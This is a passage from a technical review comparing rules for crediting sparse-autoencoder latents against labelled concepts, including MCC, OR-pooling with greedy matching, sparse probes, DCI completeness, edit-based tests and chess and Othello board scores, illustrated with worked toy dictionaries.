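Choosing a latent on one set of data and measuring it on another prevents it from scoring well merely because it was the luckiest of thousands. If a concept has several values, such as positive, neutral and negative sentiment, each value is scored separately, and those scores are averaged within the concept before any averaging across concepts.

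*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for another combination, an exclusive match of activations. It shares three authors with the paper by Mueller and colleagues.

| | Compares | Can a latent match several variables? | Averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Decoder directions with true directions | No | Matched pairs |
| Mueller and colleagues | Activations with labels | Yes | Concepts |
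| Joshi and colleagues | Activations with true values | No | Matched pairs |

Whether a split scores well can depend on whether latents are compared by decoder direction or by activations. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents with identical decoder directions may never fire together, and that two with perpendicular directions may fire in exact proportion, even when the latents' SAEs reconstruct perfectly. If all 50 latents in D had the L direction as their decoder direction, comparing directions would give D a perfect 1 for L. If activations are compared instead, and latents always fire at the same strength, the best correlations are 0.827 for A, 0.758 for B, 0.823 for C and 0.134 for D. D's correlation is still higher than its F1 of 0.039, because a rare latent with no false alarms has a correlation close to the square root of its recall.

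Joshi and colleagues tested their version on artificial codes with a preset relation to the true variables. In one test, they spread each variable over several units, for example by dividing its range into intervals with one unit for each. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per variable to about 0.65 with ten, although the units together still determined the variable. B is penalized in the same way when only one latent may count.

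Their version can also be too generous. Because it averages only over matched pairs, it gave a perfect score to a code that had kept one variable and dropped the rest. It approaches 1 for a code that mixes all the variables if the variables themselves are strongly correlated. And it gave 0.83 to pure noise when there were twice as many samples as units. They derive that the chance score grows roughly as

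$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n_{\text{samples}}}}$$

and warn against relying on MCC when the number of units exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. That cut-off seems too strict for large dictionaries, since the formula gives a chance score of only 0.05 for 4,000 latents and 8,000 samples. Their other advice, to report the score of a random code of the same size, avoids having to choose a cut-off.

### Letting several latents count

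A rule that pools latents can credit a split. In a logical OR, the pool fires whenever at least one of its members does. If $z_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the chosen set of latents, the score is

$$F_1\Big(y_v,\ \bigvee_{i \in S} z_i\Big).$$

Klotz and colleagues use this rule and build the set greedily, adding one latent at a time. Their formula for the final score has the AND symbol, but their text and algorithm use OR. With AND, B would score 0 because its two latents never fire together.

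A pool that covers $c$ of the 100 L-words with no false alarms has an F1 of $2c/(100+c)$. With two latents, B covers all 100 words and scores 1. C covers 73 and scores 146/173, or 0.844. D covers 4 and scores 8/104, or 0.077. A gains nothing from a second latent and stays at 0.842. Without a limit on the number of latents, B, C and D all reach 1.

Another option is to add a latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, the threshold from the first-letter experiments. B's second latent raises F1 by 0.25, so B still scores 1. C's first word latent would raise it by only 0.020, so C stays at 0.824. In D, going from $j$ latents to $j+1$ raises F1 by

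$$\frac{100}{(50+j)(51+j)}.$$

The eighth latent adds 0.0302 and the ninth would add 0.0292, so D stops at eight latents. They cover 16 words, for an F1 of 32/116, or 0.276.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, one latent | 0.842 | 0.750 | 0.824 | 0.039 |
| F1, two latents | 0.842 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.077 |
| F1, no limit | 0.842 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| F1, each added latent must raise it by over 0.03 | 0.842 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.276 |
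| Completeness (defined below) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

A drops from first place to last as the rules allow more latents. All its mistakes are in one latent, and combining latents with OR can add hits but can't remove false alarms. B rises from third to first once a second latent counts, because its two latents are exact complements. C slightly overtakes A with two latents, but falls behind again under the 0.03 rule, which excludes word latents as too small. D rises from last place to a tie for first only when the rule allows all 50 latents.

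The 0.03 rule rejects latents that cover three words in C but accepts latents that cover only two in D, because an extra hit raises F1 more when recall is low. D therefore gets some credit for a pool of eight arbitrary words.

A k-sparse probe also pools latents, but it learns a weight for each. It predicts that the variable is present when

$$b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i h_i > 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where $h_i$ is the latent's activation, $w_i$ its weight and $b$ a constant. For B, C and D, the probe can do exactly what an OR does, since positive weights and a low enough threshold make any one latent sufficient. It can also do things that an OR can't. Suppose A had another latent that fired on precisely the ten tokens behind its false alarms. A probe could give that latent a negative weight and raise F1 from 0.842 to 160/180, or 0.889. An OR would gain nothing from it.

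The rules also differ when a variable combines two others. Klotz and colleagues motivate pooling with the attribute "striped belly", which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. Suppose the stripe latent fires on 200 images and the belly latent on 400, and both fire on exactly the 100 images with a striped belly. The stripe latent alone has an F1 of 0.67. An OR of the two fires on 500 images, so its F1 is only 0.33. A probe that requires both latents to fire scores 1, if their activations are steady enough for a single threshold. An OR over latents therefore suits variables that divide into separate cases, as L does into lowercase and uppercase, but it can miss variables that latents encode jointly.

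This flexibility makes a probe's success harder to interpret than an OR's. A high probe score shows that a few latents contain the information in linear form, but the probe may use subtractions and thresholds that nobody would guess from the latents' labels. In an OR, each latent can account for its own share of the hits.

Mueller and colleagues trained k-sparse probes on SAE latents to detect the voice, tense, sentiment and domain of artificially generated sentences. For most SAE designs, performance levelled off at around ten latents, but ReLU SAEs were still improving between 10 and 50 latents. A rule that credits only one latent would have understated what these SAEs represent, even though the concepts were simple.

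### Completeness and disentanglement

Another approach uses all the latents and measures how widely the variable is spread. Eastwood and Williams introduced it in 2018 as the DCI framework, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended it. A researcher first trains a model to predict each variable from the latents. The model yields an importance $R_{iv} \ge 0$ for each latent $i$ and variable $v$, scaled so that the importances for each variable sum to 1. Completeness measures how concentrated they are:

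$$C_v = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{iv} \log_m R_{iv},$$

where a term with $R_{iv} = 0$ counts as zero. The score is 1 if one latent has all the importance and 0 if all $m$ latents share it equally. The overall score is the mean over variables.

In the example, let importance be proportional to the number of L-words a latent covers. A has one relevant latent, so its completeness is 1. For the others, natural logarithms are easier, with a division by $\ln 50 = 3.912$ to convert to base 50:

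$$C_{\text{B}} = 1 - \frac{-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4}{3.912} = 1 - \frac{0.673}{3.912} = 0.83,$$

$$C_{\text{C}} = 1 - \frac{-0.7\ln 0.7 - 10 \times 0.03\ln 0.03}{3.912} = 1 - \frac{1.302}{3.912} = 0.67,$$

$$C_{\text{D}} = 1 - \frac{-50 \times 0.02\ln 0.02}{3.912} = 1 - \frac{3.912}{3.912} = 0.$$

Completeness ranks the dictionaries by concentration alone, so A gets a perfect score although it misses 20 L-words. It would still get one if its latent covered only two L-words. The framework reports accuracy separately as informativeness (1 minus the prediction error), and completeness is hard to interpret without it.

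The score also depends on the width of the dictionary. If B had 16,384 latents instead of 50 and the extra ones never fired on L-words, its completeness would rise from 0.83 to 0.93 because the base of the logarithm would change. The same change would raise D's completeness from 0 to 0.60. L would be represented no better in either case, so comparing completeness between dictionaries of different widths can be misleading.

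Disentanglement asks the opposite question, whether each latent matters for only one variable. It rescales a latent's importances to sum to 1 across the $n$ variables:

$$P_{iv} = \frac{R_{iv}}{\sum_{u} R_{iu}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{v=1}^{n} P_{iv}\log_n P_{iv}.$$

The overall score is a weighted mean of the $D_i$, in which each latent's weight is its share of all the importance:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i D_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} R_{iv}.$$

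Disentanglement is undefined with only one reference variable, so suppose the researcher adds a second, "capitalised". Suppose also that B's two latents detect lowercase and uppercase L, and that the uppercase latent covers 40% of L-words and 10% of capitalised tokens. Its rescaled importances are then 0.8 and 0.2, and its disentanglement is only 0.28. The latent has one clear meaning, but that meaning falls under two reference variables. Low disentanglement can therefore come from overlap between reference variables as well as from a latent that mixes concepts.

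Eastwood and colleagues give an extreme case in which each unit contains an equal mixture of all the variables. Disentanglement is 0, even though a linear model can recover every variable perfectly. Adding units can raise the score without removing the mixing. Joshi and colleagues found that disentanglement for a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as they went from 1.5 units per variable to 10. Disentanglement stayed near 1 on the codes that spread each variable over its own group of units, although MCC fell on those codes.

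Mueller and colleagues applied the framework to SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and Gemma-2-2B. They found high disentanglement and informativeness but low completeness, which they interpreted as widespread feature splitting. Low completeness does not by itself establish splitting, because C and D also have lower completeness than B, and neither is a clean split into a few nameable parts. Many of their ReLU SAEs look more like diffuse codes, with roughly 40% to 50% of latents active on a typical input.

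Even when disentanglement was high, raising the activation of the best latent for one concept often changed the model's representation of unrelated concepts too. All the rules described here measure how well latents detect a variable, and a latent can detect a variable well without being a reliable way to control it.

### Dividing the credit

Suvorikova and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two dictionaries that allows a latent to be shared but not counted twice. Each latent receives a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. A transport plan $P$ then assigns the mass $a_j$ of each latent in the first dictionary to latents in the second, whose masses are $b_k$, so that

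$$\sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k.$$

The plan keeps the total penalty for moving mass between latents low. Each unit of mass moved between latents $j$ and $k$ adds a penalty of $2(1-\rho_{jk})$, where the similarity $\rho_{jk}$ measures how strongly the two fire together, so the penalty is larger for less similar latents.

The rule can be adapted to a reference variable by comparing each dictionary with an ideal latent that fires on exactly the 100 L-words. If all latents fire at the same strength and only those that fire on L-words are included, B's two pieces receive 60% and 40% of the ideal latent's mass. The average cost is 0.31 for A, 0.56 for B, 0.72 for C and 1.72 for D, out of a maximum of 2. The dictionaries rank in the same order as for completeness, but A no longer gets a perfect score because its errors make it less similar to the ideal.

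This rule also represents absorption as a fractional match. Suppose one dictionary has separate latents for a general feature and a specific one, while another has a counterpart to the general latent and an absorbing latent that absorbs 30% of the general latent's squared activation. In an idealised model with only these four latents, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the optimal plan sends 70% of the general latent's mass to its counterpart and 30% to the absorbing latent. The plan also sends all of the specific latent's mass to the absorbing latent. An exclusive rule would have to match the general latent to only one of the two.

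These fractions are clean only in such a restricted comparison. In a full dictionary, the same mass can be split among all the latents. The computed plan also includes a smoothing term, which sends at least a little mass between every pair of latents.

### When a pool becomes a lookup table

With no limit on the number of latents in the OR, D reaches a perfect F1 because it has a separate latent for every L-word. The same latents could match any other property that depends only on which word is present. If a researcher marks 25 of D's 50 words at random and treats the mark as a variable, an OR over the 25 corresponding latents has an F1 of 1. B has only two latents, and if the marked words are split evenly between them, its best F1 is 0.67, which it gets by firing on all the L-words.

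With 50 separate word latents, the researcher can form $2^{50}$ different pools, about a thousand trillion. The researcher uses the labels to choose among them, so the grouping comes from the labels, and the perfect score shows only that the dictionary can tell the words apart. In B, nearly all of the grouping is already in the dictionary.

Testing on new words reveals the difference between B and D. If the researcher chooses the pool using 40 of D's words and tests it on the other ten, no latent in the pool fires and recall is 0. B's two latents would still cover all the L-words. Testing on new occurrences of the same 40 words would not reveal the problem, because D's latents fire on those too. Comparison with an untrained SAE, which Klotz and colleagues use to correct for chance matches, would not reveal it either, because an untrained SAE is unlikely to have clean latents for single words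 and so would score far below D.

### Whether words are on the list

The word latents in D look like failures only because L is the sole reference variable. If the researcher adds the 50 words themselves to the list, each word latent becomes a perfect match for its word:

| Score for D | Only L on the list | L and the 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Best latent per variable, mean F1 | 0.039 | 0.981 |
| Best variable per latent, mean F1 | 0.039 | 1.000 |
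| Exclusive matching, mean F1 over matched pairs | 0.039 | 1.000 |
| Mean completeness | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Both columns use the same dictionary, and its score for L under the best-latent rule is the same in both, but that score now counts for only 1/51 of the average. Under exclusive matching, L is left out entirely, because there are 51 variables but only 50 latents, and the best pairing assigns none to L.

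Adding C's ten words to the list raises C's average over its eleven latents from 0.128 to 0.984, while its main latent's F1 for L stays at 0.824. On the longer list, ten latents that had looked like clutter count as successes, although they also cause the main latent to miss 30 L-words.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence for their own scores, since a latent can't match a concept that nobody has annotated, and coarse annotations make matches unreliable. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with an electrical circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so a code that keeps all four quantities and a code that keeps only temperature and current are both correct descriptions. They conclude that the right level depends on the task and can't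 be determined from the representation alone.

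## What happens when several latents may jointly match a labelled concept?

Dictionaries A to D show what each credit rule can do in principle. Researchers have also applied joint matching to SAEs trained on image and language models. A set of latents usually matched a concept better than the best single latent. But a good match did not guarantee that the set would respond when only the concept changed, or that the model relied on those latents.

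### Building a set one latent at a time

The greedy search that Klotz and colleagues use, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), treats labels and latents as yes-or-no signals, and any activation above zero counts as firing. For a concept such as "horse", it works as follows:

1. Mark every image that shows a horse as uncovered.
2. Pick the latent whose firings best match the uncovered images.
3. Combine its firings with those of the set by an OR, and mark the horse images on which it fires as covered.
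4. Compare the enlarged set with the original labels. If F1 has not risen, drop the new latent and stop. Otherwise keep it and return to step 2, until the set reaches a maximum size $k$.

For step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary F1, and a smaller $\beta$ makes false alarms more costly relative to misses. That helps because later latents can fill in missed images, whereas an OR can never remove a false alarm. Suppose that 100 images show a horse and that three latents respond to them:

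| Latent | Horse images | Other images | F1 | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 50 | 0.696 | 0.645 |
| Q | 50 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| R | the other 50 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

Half of P's hits are on images that Q covers, and half are on images that R covers. If step 2 uses F1, FBMP picks P first, then adds Q and R, and ends with an F1 of 0.80 because P's false alarms remain. If step 2 uses $F_{0.5}$, FBMP picks only Q and R and reaches an F1 of 1. In tests on labelled photographs of birds, using F1 gave good scores with few latents but soon stopped improving, while smaller values of $\beta$ needed more latents and tended to reach higher final scores. Klotz and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.5$ as a compromise.

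The search can stop too early because step 2 penalizes a latent for firing on images that the set already covers, even though this would not lower the final score. Suppose the set covers 90 of the 100 horse images with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.947. One candidate fires on five of the ten uncovered images and on ten images without horses. A second fires on the same five and on 40 horse images that the set already covers. FBMP tries the first, F1 falls to 0.927, and the search ends, even though the second would have raised F1 to 0.974. An FBMP score is therefore a lower limit on the score of the best OR of the same size.

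### What joint matching gained

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used four designs (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU) and six widths from 128 to 4,096 latents. Their reference variables were human annotations from two image collections, covering 312 attributes of birds in CUB, such as bill shape, and 80 kinds of object in COCO.

A higher joint score is not informative by itself. If step 2 uses F1, the first latent that FBMP picks is the best single match, and the stopping rule never lets F1 fall, so the joint score can't be lower than the single-latent score, even in a dictionary of random latents. A wider dictionary can also raise the score by offering more chances of a lucky match. Untrained SAEs with random weights scored steadily higher as their width increased from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both collections and with both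 vision models.

The researchers correct for this by running the same matching method on an untrained SAE and subtracting its score:

$$\Delta = \text{score}_{\text{trained}} - \text{score}_{\text{untrained}}.$$

The correction can change which dictionary scores higher. If a small dictionary scores 0.45 and a large one 0.48, and their untrained counterparts score 0.10 and 0.18, the corrected scores are 0.35 and 0.30.

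After the correction, sets of up to three latents still scored higher than single latents for all four SAE designs, on both collections and with both vision models. The advantage on birds was larger with DINOv2, where single-latent scores stayed low at every width. On COCO, the advantage was smaller for JumpReLU than for the other designs. Allowing more than three latents barely raised the scores.

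How the set was chosen mattered as much as its size. A simpler method than FBMP takes the $k$ latents with the best individual scores, but these latents often respond to the same images and add mainly false alarms. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO with $k = 10$, the simpler method had corrected scores of 0.08 at 256 latents and 0.16 at 2,048, while FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40.

One result looks like splitting. For JumpReLU SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the joint score rose as the dictionary grew from 256 to 4,096 latents, while the single-latent score slowly fell. A researcher who credited only one latent would conclude that the wider dictionaries represent these attributes worse, when they appear to represent them better but spread each one across more latents.

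Joint matching still fell well short of linear probes trained on CLIP's own output. One reason may be that many bird attributes combine a colour or pattern with a body part, and an OR of latents can't require both. For "orange upperparts", the matched set in one 256-latent dictionary captured the colour but not its place on the body, responding strongly to three birds that were orange underneath and that annotators had not given that label.

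### How many latents does a concept take?

With the limit raised to 20 latents, FBMP matched half of the 312 bird attributes to sets of five or fewer latents in one TopK dictionary. Very few attributes needed more than ten, and Klotz and colleagues suspect that the SAE had not properly learned those. The set sizes probably overstate the number of meaningful parts, because FBMP keeps any latent that raises F1, whereas the rule from the first-letter experiments required a rise of more than 0.03.

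Matching simple properties of sentences took more latents. Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, so that they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present-tense, positive and about science. The four properties have 11 possible values in total.

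K-sparse probes needed about ten latents for most designs, as the low completeness scores suggested, though the number depends partly on how the researchers chose the latents. On Pythia-70M, ranking latents by their weights in a larger probe worked better for small sets, while ranking by the difference in mean activation generally overtook it somewhere between five and ten latents. A probe can also give latents negative weights, so the ten latents in a probe may not all be pieces of a split feature.

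The probe results also do not rule out a lookup table like dictionary D, with one latent for each of several past-tense verbs. The test sentences come from the same grammar as the training sentences, so they would not reveal one.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied SAEs for GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three variables describe each sentence: the name that occurs once (Mary), the name that occurs twice (John), and which of the two comes first. The SAEs spread the third variable, which has two possible values, over at least ten latents.

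Makelov and colleagues use the term "over-splitting" for the scattering of this last variable, position, across latents. It happened even when the SAE could have used those latents for other variables. To check whether it was an accident of training, they changed the random seed and the training data. The pieces from different runs resembled one another more than chance would predict, so random variation can't fully explain the splitting.

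Their toy model suggests another cause. In it, 1,000 random latents beat the best two at every sparsity penalty they tried. Each artificial activation is one of two opposite points, $\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus random noise in 100 dimensions. The points have length 2, so they contribute 4 to the average squared length of an activation, while the noise contributes 100. A person would label which point the activation came from, but that variable accounts for only about 4% of what the SAE has to reconstruct. Two latents that mark the points leave nearly all of the noise unexplained, while a thousand can also capture some of it.

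FBMP would give an over-split variable full credit if the limit on the number of latents were high enough. If ten latents each cover a different tenth of the sentences with one position, and none has false alarms, F1 is 0.18 for one latent, 0.46 for three and 1 for all ten. The variable therefore looks poorly represented with the usual limit of three but perfectly represented with a limit of 20. Neither score shows whether a person could name the pieces, so the number of latents used needs to appear beside the score.

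An OR can also score latents too low. Makelov and colleagues describe a possible code for names in which each latent stands for a pair of names and each name belongs to two pairs. "Mary" might activate one latent for Mary and John and another for Mary and Anna. If all names are equally common, either latent alone has an F1 of 0.67 for "Mary". An OR of the two also fires on John and Anna, which lowers the F1 to 0.50, so FBMP would stop after one latent. Requiring both latents to fire would identify Mary perfectly. The researchers' experiments suggested that their SAEs had learned something closer to this overlapping code than to a code with one latent per name.

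### Changing one attribute of an image

Even a well-matched set of latents may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. In one TopK dictionary with 2,048 latents, the best match for "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis-related images, not all of which showed a ball. Such a latent can score well on ordinary photographs because balls and tennis often appear together.

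Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image-editing model changed a single attribute of a bird, such as by turning a plain breast into a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After automatic and manual checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 object pairs remained. The researchers then tested whether the latents that FBMP had matched on the original photographs switched on or off as they should.

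Let $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ show whether latent $i$ fires (1) or not (0) before and after the edit. For a matched set $S$, the response is

$$\delta_S = \max_{i \in S} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in S} z_i,$$

which is 1 if the set switches on, $-1$ if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) averages the responses over all pairs and subtracts the average for removed attributes from the average for added ones:

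$$\text{TAPAScore} = \overline{\delta}_{\text{added}} - \overline{\delta}_{\text{removed}}.$$

Suppose that, in 100 bird pairs, the set for the added attribute switches on in 40 and off in 5, while the set for the removed attribute switches on in 10 and off in 30. The averages are 0.35 and $-0.20$, so the score is 0.55. The highest possible score is 2 for birds and 1 for objects, because the object edits only remove things.

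Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained SAEs and random activations, which both scored near zero. Several established measures failed this check. One of them, which compares the neighbourhoods of data points before and after encoding, gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

Among trained SAEs, however, better label matches did not always come with better responses. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird representations, the corrected matching score peaked at 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller width and then dropped sharply. On COCO, matching scores rose with width and levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, TAPAScore declined for BatchTopK and TopK, and for JumpReLU at 4,096 latents.

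The pattern has exceptions. Matryoshka SAEs on COCO responded better up to 2,048 latents, although their scores were lower overall. JumpReLU SAEs on birds stayed fairly stable with joint matching. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on birds the Matryoshka SAEs did best at the largest widths. Across all the CLIP dictionaries, matching score and TAPAScore correlated positively on birds. On objects, the correlation was near zero for joint matches and negative for single latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, but their results don't establish one width that suits every model and design.

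Chance matches may explain part of the conflict. FBMP chooses and scores a set of latents on the same labels, and a wider dictionary has more latents that happen to fit those labels. Lucky matches should fail on edited images, which are a new test. Subtracting an untrained SAE's score helps, but a trained SAE also has many latents for real things that accompany a concept, such as tennis, which an untrained SAE lacks. Overfitting during SAE training is a less likely explanation on COCO, where reconstruction of unseen images kept improving with width.

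TAPAScore doesn't measure changes in other attributes, so Klotz and colleagues measured those separately. When an edit was meant to change a single attribute, sets matched to other attributes still switched state in 12% of cases on objects and 21% on birds, which they consider low. Some of these switches may be due to flawed edits, because reviewers rejected about a tenth of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

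A high TAPAScore is evidence that changing the image causes the matched latents to respond. It does not show whether the vision model uses what those latents represent, because the researchers never changed the latents themselves. They suggest doing so in future work.

### Changing the latents and measuring the effect

For each of the 11 values, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues took the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with the label. They set it to five times its highest activation in the training data and added back the reconstruction error. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how far each of the 11 values had shifted.

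They compared the intended effect with the side effects:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the intended value}|}{\sum |\text{changes in values of other properties}|}.$$

Independence is the reverse comparison. It divides the same intended effect by the combined effect on that value of steering the latents for other properties. The table gives averages for SAEs trained on sentences in which one pair of values, science and positive sentiment, had a correlation of 0.1. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) trains on the differences between the activations of two sentences.

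| SAE design | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

These selectivity scores look worse than they are because they sum the side effects on eight other values, on average. A score of 0.25 means that a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect, and a score of 0.84 means that it is about 15% as large. A single side effect can also count twice, since pushing a sentence towards the past tense pushes it away from the present. Still, side effects half as large as the intended effect show poor selectivity, which the disentanglement scores did not reveal.

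Mueller and colleagues examined several explanations for why steering one latent affected several properties. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output instead of their correlation with the label made the effects larger but slightly less selective. Raising the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data to 0.9 left the overall pattern much the same. When the researchers steered two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00), which showed that each latent affected several properties by itself and did not interfere with the other.

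Absorption could produce such side effects, because an absorbing latent's decoder direction includes the general concept, so steering the latent adds that concept too. Mixing in the decoder would have a similar effect. The study did not test for either, and steering a latent at five times its maximum may cause effects that don't occur in normal use.

The researchers steered one latent for each value, even though their probes had needed about ten latents to detect a value well. This leaves open whether steering all ten together would control a property better or only combine their side effects.

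Makelov and colleagues came closer to testing a whole set. They began by confirming that their three variables described what GPT-2 small uses in the name task. For each value $v$ of a variable, they computed the vector

$$u_v = \text{mean activation when the value is } v \;-\; \text{overall mean activation}.$$

These vectors form a supervised dictionary, with one direction for each value. To change a name from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $u_{\text{Anna}}$. They then compared the model's answer after this edit with its answer after they inserted the actual activation from a sentence about Anna. The answers agreed more than 80% of the time at every part of the model they tested. Describing each sentence by its first, second and third names instead also seems natural, but it approximated the model's activations poorly.

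The supervised dictionary can reveal when an SAE misses a variable that matters to the model. At one attention head, the supervised vectors for the single-occurrence name and the repeated name affected the answer by about the same amount. SAEs trained there, with up to 8,192 latents, often had a matching latent for all 216 possible single-occurrence names, but never for more than 22 of the 216 repeated names. Vectors for the single-occurrence names were slightly longer, and shrinking them led the SAEs to learn more of the repeated names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. They counted a name as found only if one latent had an F1 above 0.5, so some of the missing names may have been represented by several latents together.

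To test whether SAE latents can replace the supervised vectors, the researchers changed up to two, four or six latents at a time. A greedy search chose the latents for each sentence to bring its activation as close as possible to that of the altered sentence. The search did not consider the latents' meanings and could choose different latents each time, so it did not penalise splitting. In SAEs trained on the name task, these edits could change position and, to a small extent, the single-occurrence name. They required more changes than edits with the supervised dictionary, which always swap one vector for another. Over-splitting did not prevent control of position, presumably because only a few of the split latents are active in any one sentence.

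In these task-trained SAEs, label matches were a fairly good guide to which latents were useful. Choosing latents by their F1 for the old and new values worked almost as well as the unrestricted search. Keeping only the latents that matched some description with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance. Many of these matches were many-to-one, because the researchers let one latent stand for a group of up to ten names.

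SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse. They had latents that matched the same kinds of descriptions, but noticeable control often took 32 or more changes, and sometimes even 32 failed. Some edits replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained other SAEs on the name task with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, and these did about as well as the web-text SAEs. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap. But if a set has to be that large, and random directions do about as well, successful control is little evidence that the set represents the variable.

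## How does the credit rule change which dictionaries look best?

Crediting several latents together usually raises a dictionary's score, but it changes a ranking only when it raises some scores more than others. Board games are a good test of this because researchers have scored the same dictionaries both by their best single latents and by many latents together.

### Two scores for the same board

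In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on a small language model that predicts chess moves, and more than 500 on a similar model for Othello. Each model receives only a list of moves, but linear probes can recover the board position from its activations. Each reference variable records whether a given kind of piece is on a given square. Chess has 768 of these variables (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128 (two colours of disc on 64 squares).

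The first score, coverage, gives each variable its best single latent and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t} \max_{i} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of variables and $\phi_{i,t}$ is 1 when latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest activation. The researchers tried fractions from 0 to 0.9, and the best was usually 0.2 or less.

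The second score, board reconstruction, uses many latents at once:

1. On 1,000 games, label each latent with every variable that it detects with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a variable is present whenever any latent with that label fires.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one, compute F1 for each position, and average.

Board reconstruction therefore combines latents with an OR. It sets no limit on the number of latents but strictly limits false alarms. It also allows several labels to match the same latent.

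The table shows the best results for each method. As a baseline, the researchers also trained SAEs on models with random weights.

| Game and score | SAE, random model | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

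The dictionaries appear to capture about half of what the probes find when scored by coverage, but they come close to the probes when scored by reconstruction. The paper also gives lower figures for chess pieces, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, with a similar gap. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose that a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and that five latents each detect a different 20 of them without false alarms. The best latent has an F1 of 0.33, but the five together have an F1 of 1.

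For some variables the order is reversed. The researchers also tested strategic properties, such as whether the player to move can give check:

| Property | Coverage, trained model | Coverage, random model | Reconstruction, trained model | Reconstruction, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square under threat | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous move notation | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
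| Fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Coverage is higher for the last four because few latents detect these properties with a precision of 0.95, so step 1 leaves almost nothing to combine. But coverage can be high for a trivial reason, as the random model's scores show. A latent that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. If a check is available in 35% of positions, that is 0.52. Training the chess model raises coverage of "can give check" by only 0.02, but raises reconstruction by 0.24. Reconstruction gains more than coverage over the random model for every property in the table except the fork.

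### Did the two scores rank the SAEs differently?

The two board scores have very different values, but Karvonen and colleagues report no case where they rank the training methods differently. Both were higher for dictionaries with 8,192 latents than for those with 4,096, a difference that the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity did not detect. Both were also highest at moderate sparsity, where adding more active latents no longer improves reconstruction much.

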